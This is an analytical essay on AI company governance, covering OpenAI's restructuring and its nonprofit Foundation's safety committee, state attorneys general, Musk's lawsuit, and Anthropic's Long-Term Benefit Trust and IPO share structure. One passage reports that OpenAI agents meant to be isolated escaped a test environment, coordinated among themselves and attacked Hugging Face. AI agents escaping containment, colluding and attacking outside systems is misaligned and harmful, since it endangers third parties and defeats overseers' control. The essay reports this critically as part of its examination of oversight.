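Bonta had interests of his own. The memorandum opens with the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides in California, its tax payments and an economic impact of over $1 billion a year, and OpenAI's first undertaking is to stay in the state. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this commitment next to the ones on safety and charitable assets. Niebuhr expected any central power to have such interests. A state that wants a company to stay has some reason not to press it too hard, though there is no evidence that Bonta traded safety for jobs.

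### What the charity gave up and what it received

The charity exchanged its claim on everything above the caps for a share of the company from the first dollar. This gives it more from a modest success but much less from a very large one.

If OpenAI eventually paid out $852 billion, its 2026 valuation, to everyone with a claim on it, the charity would receive $602 billion under the old terms, which capped other payouts at about $250 billion in total. Under the new terms, its 26% stake would bring in about $222 billion, or $380 billion less. The charity would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the total payout were about $338 billion. If OpenAI paid out only $200 billion, the charity would receive nothing under the old terms and $52 billion under the new ones.

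This simple comparison probably exaggerates the loss, because the caps were not fixed. Microsoft's largest cap was due to rise by 20% a year, which after ten increases would add about $312 billion and leave the charity with $290 billion of the $852 billion. Investors who joined after 2023 would also have wanted claims. If those claims came to about $70 billion, the charity would do about as well under either arrangement.

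If OpenAI becomes far more valuable, however, no plausible adjustment makes up the difference. At $5 trillion, the charity would have received well over $4 trillion under the old terms, even with Microsoft's increases, less whatever later investors had negotiated. It would now receive $1.3 trillion. The warrant starts to matter at around this level, which is ten times the company's October 2025 value, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of shares the warrant covers. Critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz therefore have a strong case if one thinks that AGI may be worth many trillions and that OpenAI may be the company to build it. Someone who expects OpenAI to be a large but ordinary technology company could reasonably think the charity did well.

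Musk's $97.4 billion offer does not settle whether the restructuring was financially fair to the charity. The Foundation's stake was worth a third more than he offered, and the Foundation kept the control he had wanted to buy, but OpenAI's valuation had more than tripled in the meantime. Bonta's agreement depended on the terms being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity. Neither his office nor Moelis appears to have published a valuation, so outsiders cannot check how either state concluded that the terms were fair.

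The charity can at least use its new wealth sooner. It began 2025 with about $14 million. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes The New York Times on a tax filing the newspaper obtained, which valued the charity's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of the year. The charity also held rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, presumably the warrant.

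The Foundation's percentage stake has probably fallen since then, because OpenAI has issued new shares to raise money. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake at close to $200 billion. That would be about 23% of a company worth $852 billion, though no official figure has turned up. Dilution reduces the Foundation's share of the profits but does not affect its right to appoint directors.

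### The trial that did not decide the question

The restructuring was complete by the time Musk's lawsuit went to trial in spring 2026, but a win for Musk might have undone it. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the nine advisory jurors took less than two hours to agree that he had sued too late, so they did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach a charitable trust.

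The American Bazaar lists the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 5, 2021, August 5, 2022, and November 14, 2021. Any harm before those dates was too old to sue over. Musk filed his federal suit exactly three years after the first date and two years after the second. The for-profit arm had existed since 2019, so a donor who objected to the basic arrangement had been able to see it for years.

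Musk called the result a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder (2026)). The judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Fortune (2026)). No appellate ruling had turned up by early December 2026. The courts have therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders breached a charitable trust. The attorneys general avoided Musk's timing problem by acting before the restructuring, when OpenAI still needed something from them.

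### Whether anyone has used the new powers

Kolter testified at the trial that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. It had caused other delays by asking for more data before a final review, and he said that nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence than most oversight bodies can offer. But he did not say how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI lost by them, and Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee asked for them. Some of the delays may have come before the restructuring. A delay of a few days would be much weaker evidence than one that let a competitor get ahead.

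In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

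It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. But a committee that reviews models shortly before release will have difficulty noticing what an unreleased model does in testing. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

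The committee's members are part-time directors, and critics have found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee monitor the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He may have meant only that the safety researchers work for the PBC. If he meant it literally, his view of the Foundation's role differs from the memorandum's. OpenAI could reply that the thirteenth undertaking lets the Foundation demand whatever staff it reasonably needs. Whether the Foundation has ever done so is not public.

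On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as the second director to serve only on its board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on evaluating AI models for the US government. He also joined the safety committee and can attend the PBC's board meetings but not vote. In its announcement, the Foundation credited the attorneys general with helping to strengthen its governance. The change was modest, but it probably would not have happened by then without the attorneys general, who secured it without going to court.

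### Control in fact or in name

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, can stop it from releasing a product, and has more assets than any other charity in the country. Before the restructuring, the Foundation had almost stopped operating. Fortune (2026) reports that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year.

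A billion dollars is about 0.5% of a $200 billion stake. Private foundations generally have to pay out around 5% a year, which would be $10 billion. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that the Foundation still counts as a public charity, so this rule does not apply to it. In the Foundation's defence, most of its wealth is shares in a private company that it can't easily sell.

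In a more serious criticism, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That goes too far, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman, and Kolter has since testified about the delays. But the board that dismissed Altman lost the dispute, and its successor has not publicly overruled management on anything clearly expensive.

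Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year. Most of the Foundation's directors would therefore have to dismiss themselves to remove the PBC's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The report card also describes a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other charities have similar doubts about the Foundation's independence.

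An advantage of the overlap between the two boards is that Foundation directors who sit on the PBC's board see its plans and accounts, whereas the directors of 2023 complained that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them. An entirely separate Foundation board might be more independent but know less. Kolter and Christiano attend the PBC's meetings without being responsible for its profits. This seems a better way to get both independence and knowledge, and OpenAI could extend it to more directors.

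The restructuring also gave the Foundation a stronger interest in OpenAI's share price. Under the old terms, an ordinary product launch made little difference to its finances. Now, if a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. Its directors could sincerely believe that an early release served the mission, but Niebuhr would have suspected that the Foundation's financial interest had influenced their belief.

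A public offering would make OpenAI's share price visible every day. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, though Inside Philanthropy reports that it had not decided when to list. The Foundation can keep its Class N stock after a listing, and critics have asked OpenAI to confirm that it will. New investors would presumably learn of the Foundation's powers before they bought shares, which would make it harder for them to object later. But they would also be another group with a reason to want the Foundation not to use those powers.

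### The attorneys general since the deal

The attack on Hugging Face prompted fifteen states to demand an explanation from OpenAI on August 3, 2026, as the Iowa Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena. These states had no special agreement with OpenAI.

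California opened a formal investigation and served its own subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). Attorney General Bonta sued the company in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) connects the suit to the Hugging Face attack, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges deceptive safety claims.

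A state can bring claims of deception and public nuisance against any company, whether or not a charity controls it. Bonta's quarterly meetings with OpenAI's managers may have helped him prepare the case, but nothing public shows that they gave him warning of the attack. The memorandum gives him no power to inspect a test environment or stop a training run, and no court is known to have ruled on what it requires.

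The attorneys general had the most influence over OpenAI between December 2024 and October 2025, when the company needed both of them not to object to its restructuring and stood to lose $20 billion if they took too long. They used that influence to keep the charity in control after its own directors had proposed giving up control. OpenAI now has its new structure and the investors' money, and Bonta has to ask a judge for anything the company will not agree to.

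## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company went public

The attorneys general had a say over OpenAI because it began as a charity. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation with stockholders, not as a charity, so they had to build any check they wanted on the company themselves.

### Why public benefit status was not enough

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The company first explained a weakness of the public benefit corporation, saying that the form lets directors weigh the public's interests but leaves them answerable only to stockholders. Directors are also often paid partly in stock.

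Anthropic's founders thought this mattered more for AI than for most businesses because of externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal for people outside it. The general public cannot bargain with a company the way its customers, workers and suppliers can. Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities of unprecedented size before law and custom adapted. This argument resembles Niebuhr's view of groups, but in economic terms.

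Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, described the conflict between profit and safety to Time in 2024. A company earns more the longer it has the best model on the market, but its researchers can be more confident that a model is safe the longer they test it. The founders did not want commercial pressure to force a launch they were unsure about.

Anthropic also kept the trust's role narrow. It expected the trustees to intervene only in long-range matters, such as whether its leaders were testing future models carefully enough for catastrophic risks, and not in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It added that profit and safety usually support each other, since safety research depends on building the most advanced models, which are expensive. That may well be true, but it is also a convenient belief for a company that wants to grow. The trust's value depends on what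 its trustees do when profit and safety conflict.

### How the trust works

Anthropic's first investors agreed in 2021 to an early version of the trust, called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company redesigned it with outside lawyers. Three of those lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust holds a special class of shares, Class T stock, with almost no financial value but the right to elect and remove some of the directors. Investors in the 2023 and later funding rounds received a board seat of their own.

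The trust's share of the five-member board was to grow from one seat to two, and then to three. The third seat would come on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. Anthropic raised the money so quickly that the trust gained the right to a second seat in July 2024 and a third that November, two and a half years before the 2027 date.

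The trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and hold no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the serving trustees have chosen their successors, much as the directors of many charities do. But they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone.

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can go to court if a trustee neglects them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve an aim instead of named people. It shares the company's aim of combining the pursuit of profit with the responsible development of AI and the interests of those it affects. The trustees must therefore see that the company balances these goals well, including stockholders' financial interests, rather than act as advocates for the public against it.

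Members of the public cannot sue trustees who do too little. The company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The statute that Morley and colleagues cite covers noncharitable trusts, so the attorney general has no role like the one she has with OpenAI's charity.

The trust is also entitled to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of shares carrying at least half the votes. The notice period for a share transfer is five days. Trustees who objected would have to act through the directors they had elected. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The documents public by then support this only in the sense that the trust could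 act through the board.

### Whether stockholders could overrule it

Anthropic's 2023 announcement mentioned "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not give the percentages. In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, focused his criticism on these provisions in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that the public evidence was consistent with a trust that would lose its powers as soon as it did anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders might never have to vote, because trustees who knew a vote was possible would be careful not to provoke them. He could think of no good reason to withhold the percentages unless they would make Anthropic look bad.

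A few weeks later he obtained the certificate of incorporation that the company had filed with Delaware and published the missing numbers in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could reach the threshold in two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the trust gained the right to a majority.

| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Class by class (all three needed)** | | |
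| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, sold in 2021 | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| **Or all votes counted together** | 75% | 85% |

The often-quoted figure of 85% applies to only one of the two ways stockholders could change the charter, which is a count of all votes together. They could also vote class by class, which could succeed with well under 85% of all votes but would require the approval of the founders' class. If the seven founders held equal amounts of stock, any four could have approved the change for their class before November 2025, and afterwards it would have taken six. The Series A investors, who included Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder known for funding AI safety work, could also block a class-by-class vote. If all votes were counted together, either group could block the change only if it held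 more than 15% of them. Neither count includes the trust's own shares or preferred shares without votes.

Israel told Time that Amazon and Google, both large investors, owned no voting shares. This meant they could not vote to end the trust, but it also left the decision to fewer shareholders. For example, if 40% of a company's shares carried no votes, investors whose voting shares made up 51% of all shares would have 85% of the votes.

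A charter amendment affecting the trust also needed the support of 75% of the directors, or four out of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to support the amendment. If the rule carried over to the later board of seven, six directors would have had to agree, including at least three of the trust's four. Stein-Perlman thought this protected the trust a great deal, and after looking further into who held which shares, he tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable".

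His remaining concern was the trust agreement, the contract that sets out the trustees' powers, which Anthropic had not published. Morley and colleagues say that the same amendment procedures apply to the agreement and the charter, but their description of the supermajority route mentions only stockholders, not the board. Stockholders might therefore have been able to rewrite the rules for the people who hold the Class T stock without changing the charter. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) read the charter as amended that September and found nothing in it that let stockholders override the trust, so that power presumably lay in the trust agreement. The trust also seems to have signed a separate voting agreement, likewise unpublished, which could have restricted its choice of directors.

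The Trust's designers had argued in advance that it needed a failsafe because they were trying something new, few people get such a structure right the first time, and stockholders needed protection if the trustees went badly wrong. The threshold for using the failsafe would rise as everyone gained experience and the technology became more powerful. This is a reasonable defence of having one. OpenAI's investors had no lawful way to overrule its board in November 2023, and the result was a negotiation under threat of mass resignation. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, even though an investor supermajority could end Anthropic's and OpenAI's investors have no such power over the Foundation.

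This design is a much weaker defence of secrecy. Unlike OpenAI's old board, the trustees are accountable to somebody, but only to the company and stockholders they are supposed to check. The public could at least have judged that arrangement if Anthropic had released the agreement. In late October 2026, three years after the announcement, the Journal still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

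People discussing Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that, as OpenAI had shown, those with formal power may not have it in practice. One of them thought Anthropic's staff and executives probably had more real power than its board. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, his employees could leave with him, as Altman's employees at OpenAI had threatened to do. Critics have suggested that Amodei tell his staff in advance that he would not fight such a decision and that they should not either.

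### Who served on the trust, and whom it chose

| Trustee | Known for | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Running the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | Running RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Research on AI alignment | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Running Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
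| Zach Robinson | Running effective altruism charities | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Running a national security think tank | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Serving on California's Supreme Court | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Chairing the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysics at Harvard | October 2026 | |

The trust has not had all five trustees since Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left four months later for a government post, and the remaining three trustees did not appoint anyone until June 2025. At the time of the public offering, the trust still had a vacancy.

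Christiano was the only trustee who had made a career of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still listed AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, although none of the four trustees then serving had worked mainly in it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

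The change in trustees may have had some advantages. The harms AI could cause include war, unemployment and financial panic, and Fontaine and Bernanke know far more about these than most alignment researchers do. Bernanke has also endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI, so he presumably takes the worst cases seriously. The early trustees came partly from the effective altruism movement, to which several of Anthropic's founders and first investors had ties. Newer trustees are probably less likely to share the founders' assumptions, but they are also less able to tell when a technical explanation is wrong.

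Cuéllar's departure raises a more direct question about independence. He joined in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) said that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that he left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee in the hope of a job, but the ban on owning a stake in Anthropic does less to secure independence if a trustee can resign and become an executive there. A waiting period of a year or two before former trustees could join the company would be an easy remedy.

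The trustees and the company seem to have been on warm terms throughout. When Bahl and Robinson left, both praised Anthropic's leaders in the company's announcement. People usually say such things when they leave, and the praise may have been deserved. But Niebuhr worried that even honest people who share a privilege would come to see things alike.

The trust was also slow to use its main power, electing directors. Stein-Perlman understood that it would elect its first in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of Jay Kreps, of the software company Confluent, until May 2024, two days after Stein-Perlman's post. One reader suspected a response to bad publicity, but Stein-Perlman thought the timing was probably a coincidence. Luke Muehlhauser, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, left the board at the same time, and Stein-Perlman regretted that nobody focused on safety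 replaced him. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined the board in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, joined in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined that April.

Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave trust-appointed directors a majority on the board. The trust had been entitled to appoint a majority for 17 months. Defenders point out that the charter set no deadline for using this right and that a careful search takes time. That is a fair defense of any single vacancy, but it is less convincing when both the trust and its board seats had vacancies for years.

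The majority also lasted only a little over five weeks. Kreps resigned on May 22, 2026, and his seat was still empty in October. By loops's count, that left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. Anthropic had not announced that the trust chose Liddell, and loops inferred it by elimination. However the directors were counted, the trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the empty seat.

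### What the trustees could find out

The trustees were better placed to get information from the company than OpenAI's directors were in 2023. They can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their task, and the company may refuse only for certain purposes, such as protecting customers' confidential data or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic also promised to share the results of its safety tests with them and to send them a quarterly report noting any failures to carry out its safety policy. Before a major release, they received the company's assessments of what the model could do and how well its safeguards worked.

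All of this information still came from the company, and the trustees had demanding jobs elsewhere. Some critics have proposed that the trust hire its own staff, or directly employ one of Anthropic's safety researchers so that the company could not fire that researcher for an unwelcome report. Without such help, trustees can ask for a document only once they have reason to suspect it exists.

The public learns even less. Anthropic has promised to publish a public benefit report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. In the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the trust's closing commentary takes up two of roughly 20 pages.

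The most favourable evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The Financial Times, which has reported on the trustees' meetings, said they played a part in the limited release. The decision was a serious one, because holding back its best model probably cost Anthropic a good deal of revenue. But Anthropic's executives publicly defended the restriction as their own, so the episode is evidence that the trustees were consulted, not that they could have prevailed over executives who wanted to sell the model.

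### The revised scaling policy

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and its central promise was that Anthropic would stop training more powerful systems if its safety measures could not keep up. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced the policy with a version that dropped the general form of this promise. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and committed the company to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued.

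There is a real argument for the change. A pause by Anthropic might make the world less safe if less careful companies took the lead, and withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping it on paper with no intention of honouring it. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it gave up its promise to stop while rivals were not stopping, which is when such a promise matters most. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* complains that Anthropic never clearly explained how it would decide to halt. According to Mowshowitz, the company took the same position in its registration statement as in the new policy, that it would not slow down on its own.

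Anthropic had created the trust for decisions very close to this one. The company's 2023 announcement said that trustees could, for example, ensure that leaders evaluated models for catastrophic risk instead of prioritizing the race to market. The old policy required the board to approve any change after consulting the trust, but it did not require the trust's consent. In February the trust had apparently elected only three of the six directors, one of whom had joined 11 days earlier. If the chief executive already had the casting vote, those three could not have blocked the revision even by voting together.

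No trustee is known to have objected. They may have been persuaded, or they may have argued and lost in private, but a trustee who thought the change dangerous could have resigned or published a dissent, and nobody did. The simplest explanation is that the trustees agreed with the executives. They may have been right, but the trust did not preserve the company's most burdensome promise when the executives no longer wanted to keep it.

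### The Pentagon's demands

In the same week, Anthropic's leaders took a large risk to keep two restrictions in a contract with the US Defense Department. The contract, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. Amodei publicly refused the day before, saying the company could not in good conscience accept.

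Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms linked to foreign adversaries. The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, but the designation threatened its business with every firm that sold to the military. Anthropic sued in March, and that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stand. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it heard the case.

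Anthropic's structure may have made the refusal easier. Public benefit status gave its directors a legal defence against investors who lost money. Amazon and Google, which both sell to the government, had no votes they could use to press for a settlement. Amodei also knew that the trust had the right to choose most of the board, though it had not yet fully used that right, and he may have expected the trust's directors to support him. A company's structure can influence executives in this way without anyone formally using the powers it grants, because it changes what they expect to happen if they take a stand.

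The evidence for conviction is stronger, however. Amodei announced the decision in his own name, and there is no public account of the trustees making it or insisting on it. The directors they had chosen were apparently not yet a majority of the board. OpenAI also had a body above it with a duty to put its mission first, and that body had firmer legal control than Anthropic's trust, yet OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon that same week. If structure had decided the matter, the two companies would probably have behaved more alike, or OpenAI would have been the one to hold out. Staff opinion may also have mattered, since many of Anthropic's researchers had joined because of its reputation for caution and could easily have found work elsewhere.

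Niebuhr thought individuals were capable of real sacrifice, so he would not have dismissed the refusal for coming from conviction, and Amodei and his colleagues put a good deal at risk. But people can change their convictions or leave the company, and the trust is meant to protect the mission when that happens. In February 2026 Anthropic's leaders kept one costly commitment and withdrew another, and as far as outsiders know, the trustees went along with both decisions. Showing that the trustees can oppose the company would require a case in which Amodei wanted to sign and the trust's directors stopped him.

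## What Anthropic's public offering did to the trust's power

Anthropic gave its founders new voting power just before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. On October 26 it filed a registration statement describing its business, risks and share structure to regulators and investors. Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share on November 18. When the sale closed two days later, Anthropic (2026) put the total at 1.127 billion shares, or about 6% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. The trust still has the right to choose most of the directors, but the founders now have a fixed majority of the ordinary stockholder vote and can probably block the trust's choice for one of its four seats.

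### Five classes of shares

The offering left Anthropic with five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table uses the definitions in Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, the version of the registration statement filed the day before pricing. The "general vote" covers matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

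| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | Yes | One vote a share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| T | The trust | No | Elects and removes the trust's directors |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
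| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Class F is a single share that gives the founders a fixed 50.1% of the general vote. If Anthropic issued more Class A shares, each Class A share would carry less of the vote, but the founders' percentage would stay the same. They needed this share because they own little of the company. Dario Amodei held about 2% before the offering, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

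The founders have to act together to use this power. If a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). While all seven founders remain, any four who agree can therefore outvote every public investor. If no four agree and the Class A holders split 60 to 40, the founders' votes split the same way and the public investors decide the matter.

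After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). All of their shares are Class N, which carry no general vote. In a private sale alongside the offering, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC bought another $26 billion of Class N shares. When an owner sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally turn into Class A shares, which give the buyer a vote. As long as Class F exists, that vote is only part of the 49.9%.

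### The seventh director

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Associated Press reports that the trust elects three directors by itself and that the general vote, which the founders control, elects another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

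Companies listed on Nasdaq normally have to keep executives off the committee that nominates directors. A company is exempt if one holder controls the election of most of its board, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. This exemption allows a founder to sit on Anthropic's nominating committee, which limits the trust's power over the board.

Anthropic wrote on the cover of the registration statement that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" directors who make up a majority of the "authorized" board. "Generally" allows for cases that need the committee's consent, and "authorized" means that the count includes empty seats. In October, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of the trust's four seats, and the fourth was empty. If those three hold the seats that the trust controls outright, the empty one is the seat that needs the committee's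 consent. A post by loops summarising the September charter listed four seats for the trust and didn't mention this condition, so the condition may have come with the offering.

If the trust and the founders disagree about something serious, and the directors elected by each side vote as a bloc, the result depends on the seventh seat.

| Seventh director | Vote, trust's side first | What follows |
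|---|---|---|
| Sides with the trust | 4 to 3 | The trust's side wins and could even dismiss the chief executive |
| Sides with the founders | 3 to 4 | The founders' side wins, and the trust cannot replace the seventh director alone |
| Seat empty | 3 to 3 | A tie-breaking rule decides, or the motion fails |

In practice, directors don't always vote in blocs. Hastings has run a large company himself and may often agree with the founders. If the trust were dissatisfied with one of its own three directors, it could replace that person without anyone else's approval.

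Under the September charter, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If that rule survived the offering, an empty seventh seat heavily favours the founders, because Amodei can decide any tied vote in which he has no conflict. If it did not survive, tied motions fail, and the trust's three directors could block anything that needed board approval, such as a merger, but could not pass anything on their own. Executives can usually release a product without a board vote, so the trust's side would need four votes to stop a release. It would also need four to dismiss Amodei, whether or not the tie-break rule survived.

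The founders therefore lose little if the seventh seat stays empty, and their committee can keep it empty by rejecting nominees. Even a committee acting in good faith could turn down several critics in a row because it wants an experienced, collegial director.

The arrangement also has an advantage, which is that it could make a seventh director unusually independent. Under Delaware's default rule, a director stays in office until someone elects a successor. If that rule applies here, a seventh director could serve for years, because the trust could not remove this person without the committee and the committee could not name a replacement without the trust. The founders might accept such a person as a neutral referee even if they would not accept a fourth director whom the trust could dismiss at will.

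Boards also usually choose their committees by majority vote. Unless Anthropic's charter fixes who sits on the nominating committee, a trust that can rely on four directors could have them replace the committee's members, and the founders would lose their say over the seventh seat. Three directors would not be enough, so the founders' consent matters most the first time the trust fills that seat.

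Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust cannot determine what directors or managers do from day to day. Trustees who disagree would have to remove directors, and "they may not be able to remove a majority". The trust can remove only three of the seven directors by itself, one short of a majority.

The board has set up a safety and risk committee, and the trust appointed both of its members, Narasimhan and Liddell, as directors. The committee may give them better information than the rest of the board receives. But Narasimhan runs a drug company and Liddell worked in the White House, and Reuters did not report that the committee can halt a model's release, as OpenAI's safety committee can.

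The founders have less influence over who becomes a trustee. Zinner reports that the trustees must notify the nominating committee of a new appointment but do not need its consent, and that a trustee can serve any number of terms.

### Overruling or ending the trust

Before the offering, large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Mowshowitz reads the new filing as giving a similar power to the founders and employees, who can overrule the trust if they act together.

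The definition of Class E fits this reading. Class E stock gives employees no claim on profits and no general vote, so it must exist for the few matters on which it does vote, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". If the founders could change the trust only with the employees' approval, that would explain why Anthropic created the class at the same time as the founders' share. But the cover of the registration statement does not list the matters, and neither Reuters nor the Associated Press reported what percentage of employees would have to agree or whether the directors must agree as well. Mowshowitz is probably right about who holds the power, but it is much less certain how hard that power would be to use.

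If overruling the trust requires a charter amendment, the trust's directors could refuse to propose it, provided they had the fourth vote. In September the charter let stockholders turn the trust's share into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. If the founders and employees can instead overrule the trust by rewriting its agreement, the board might play no part.

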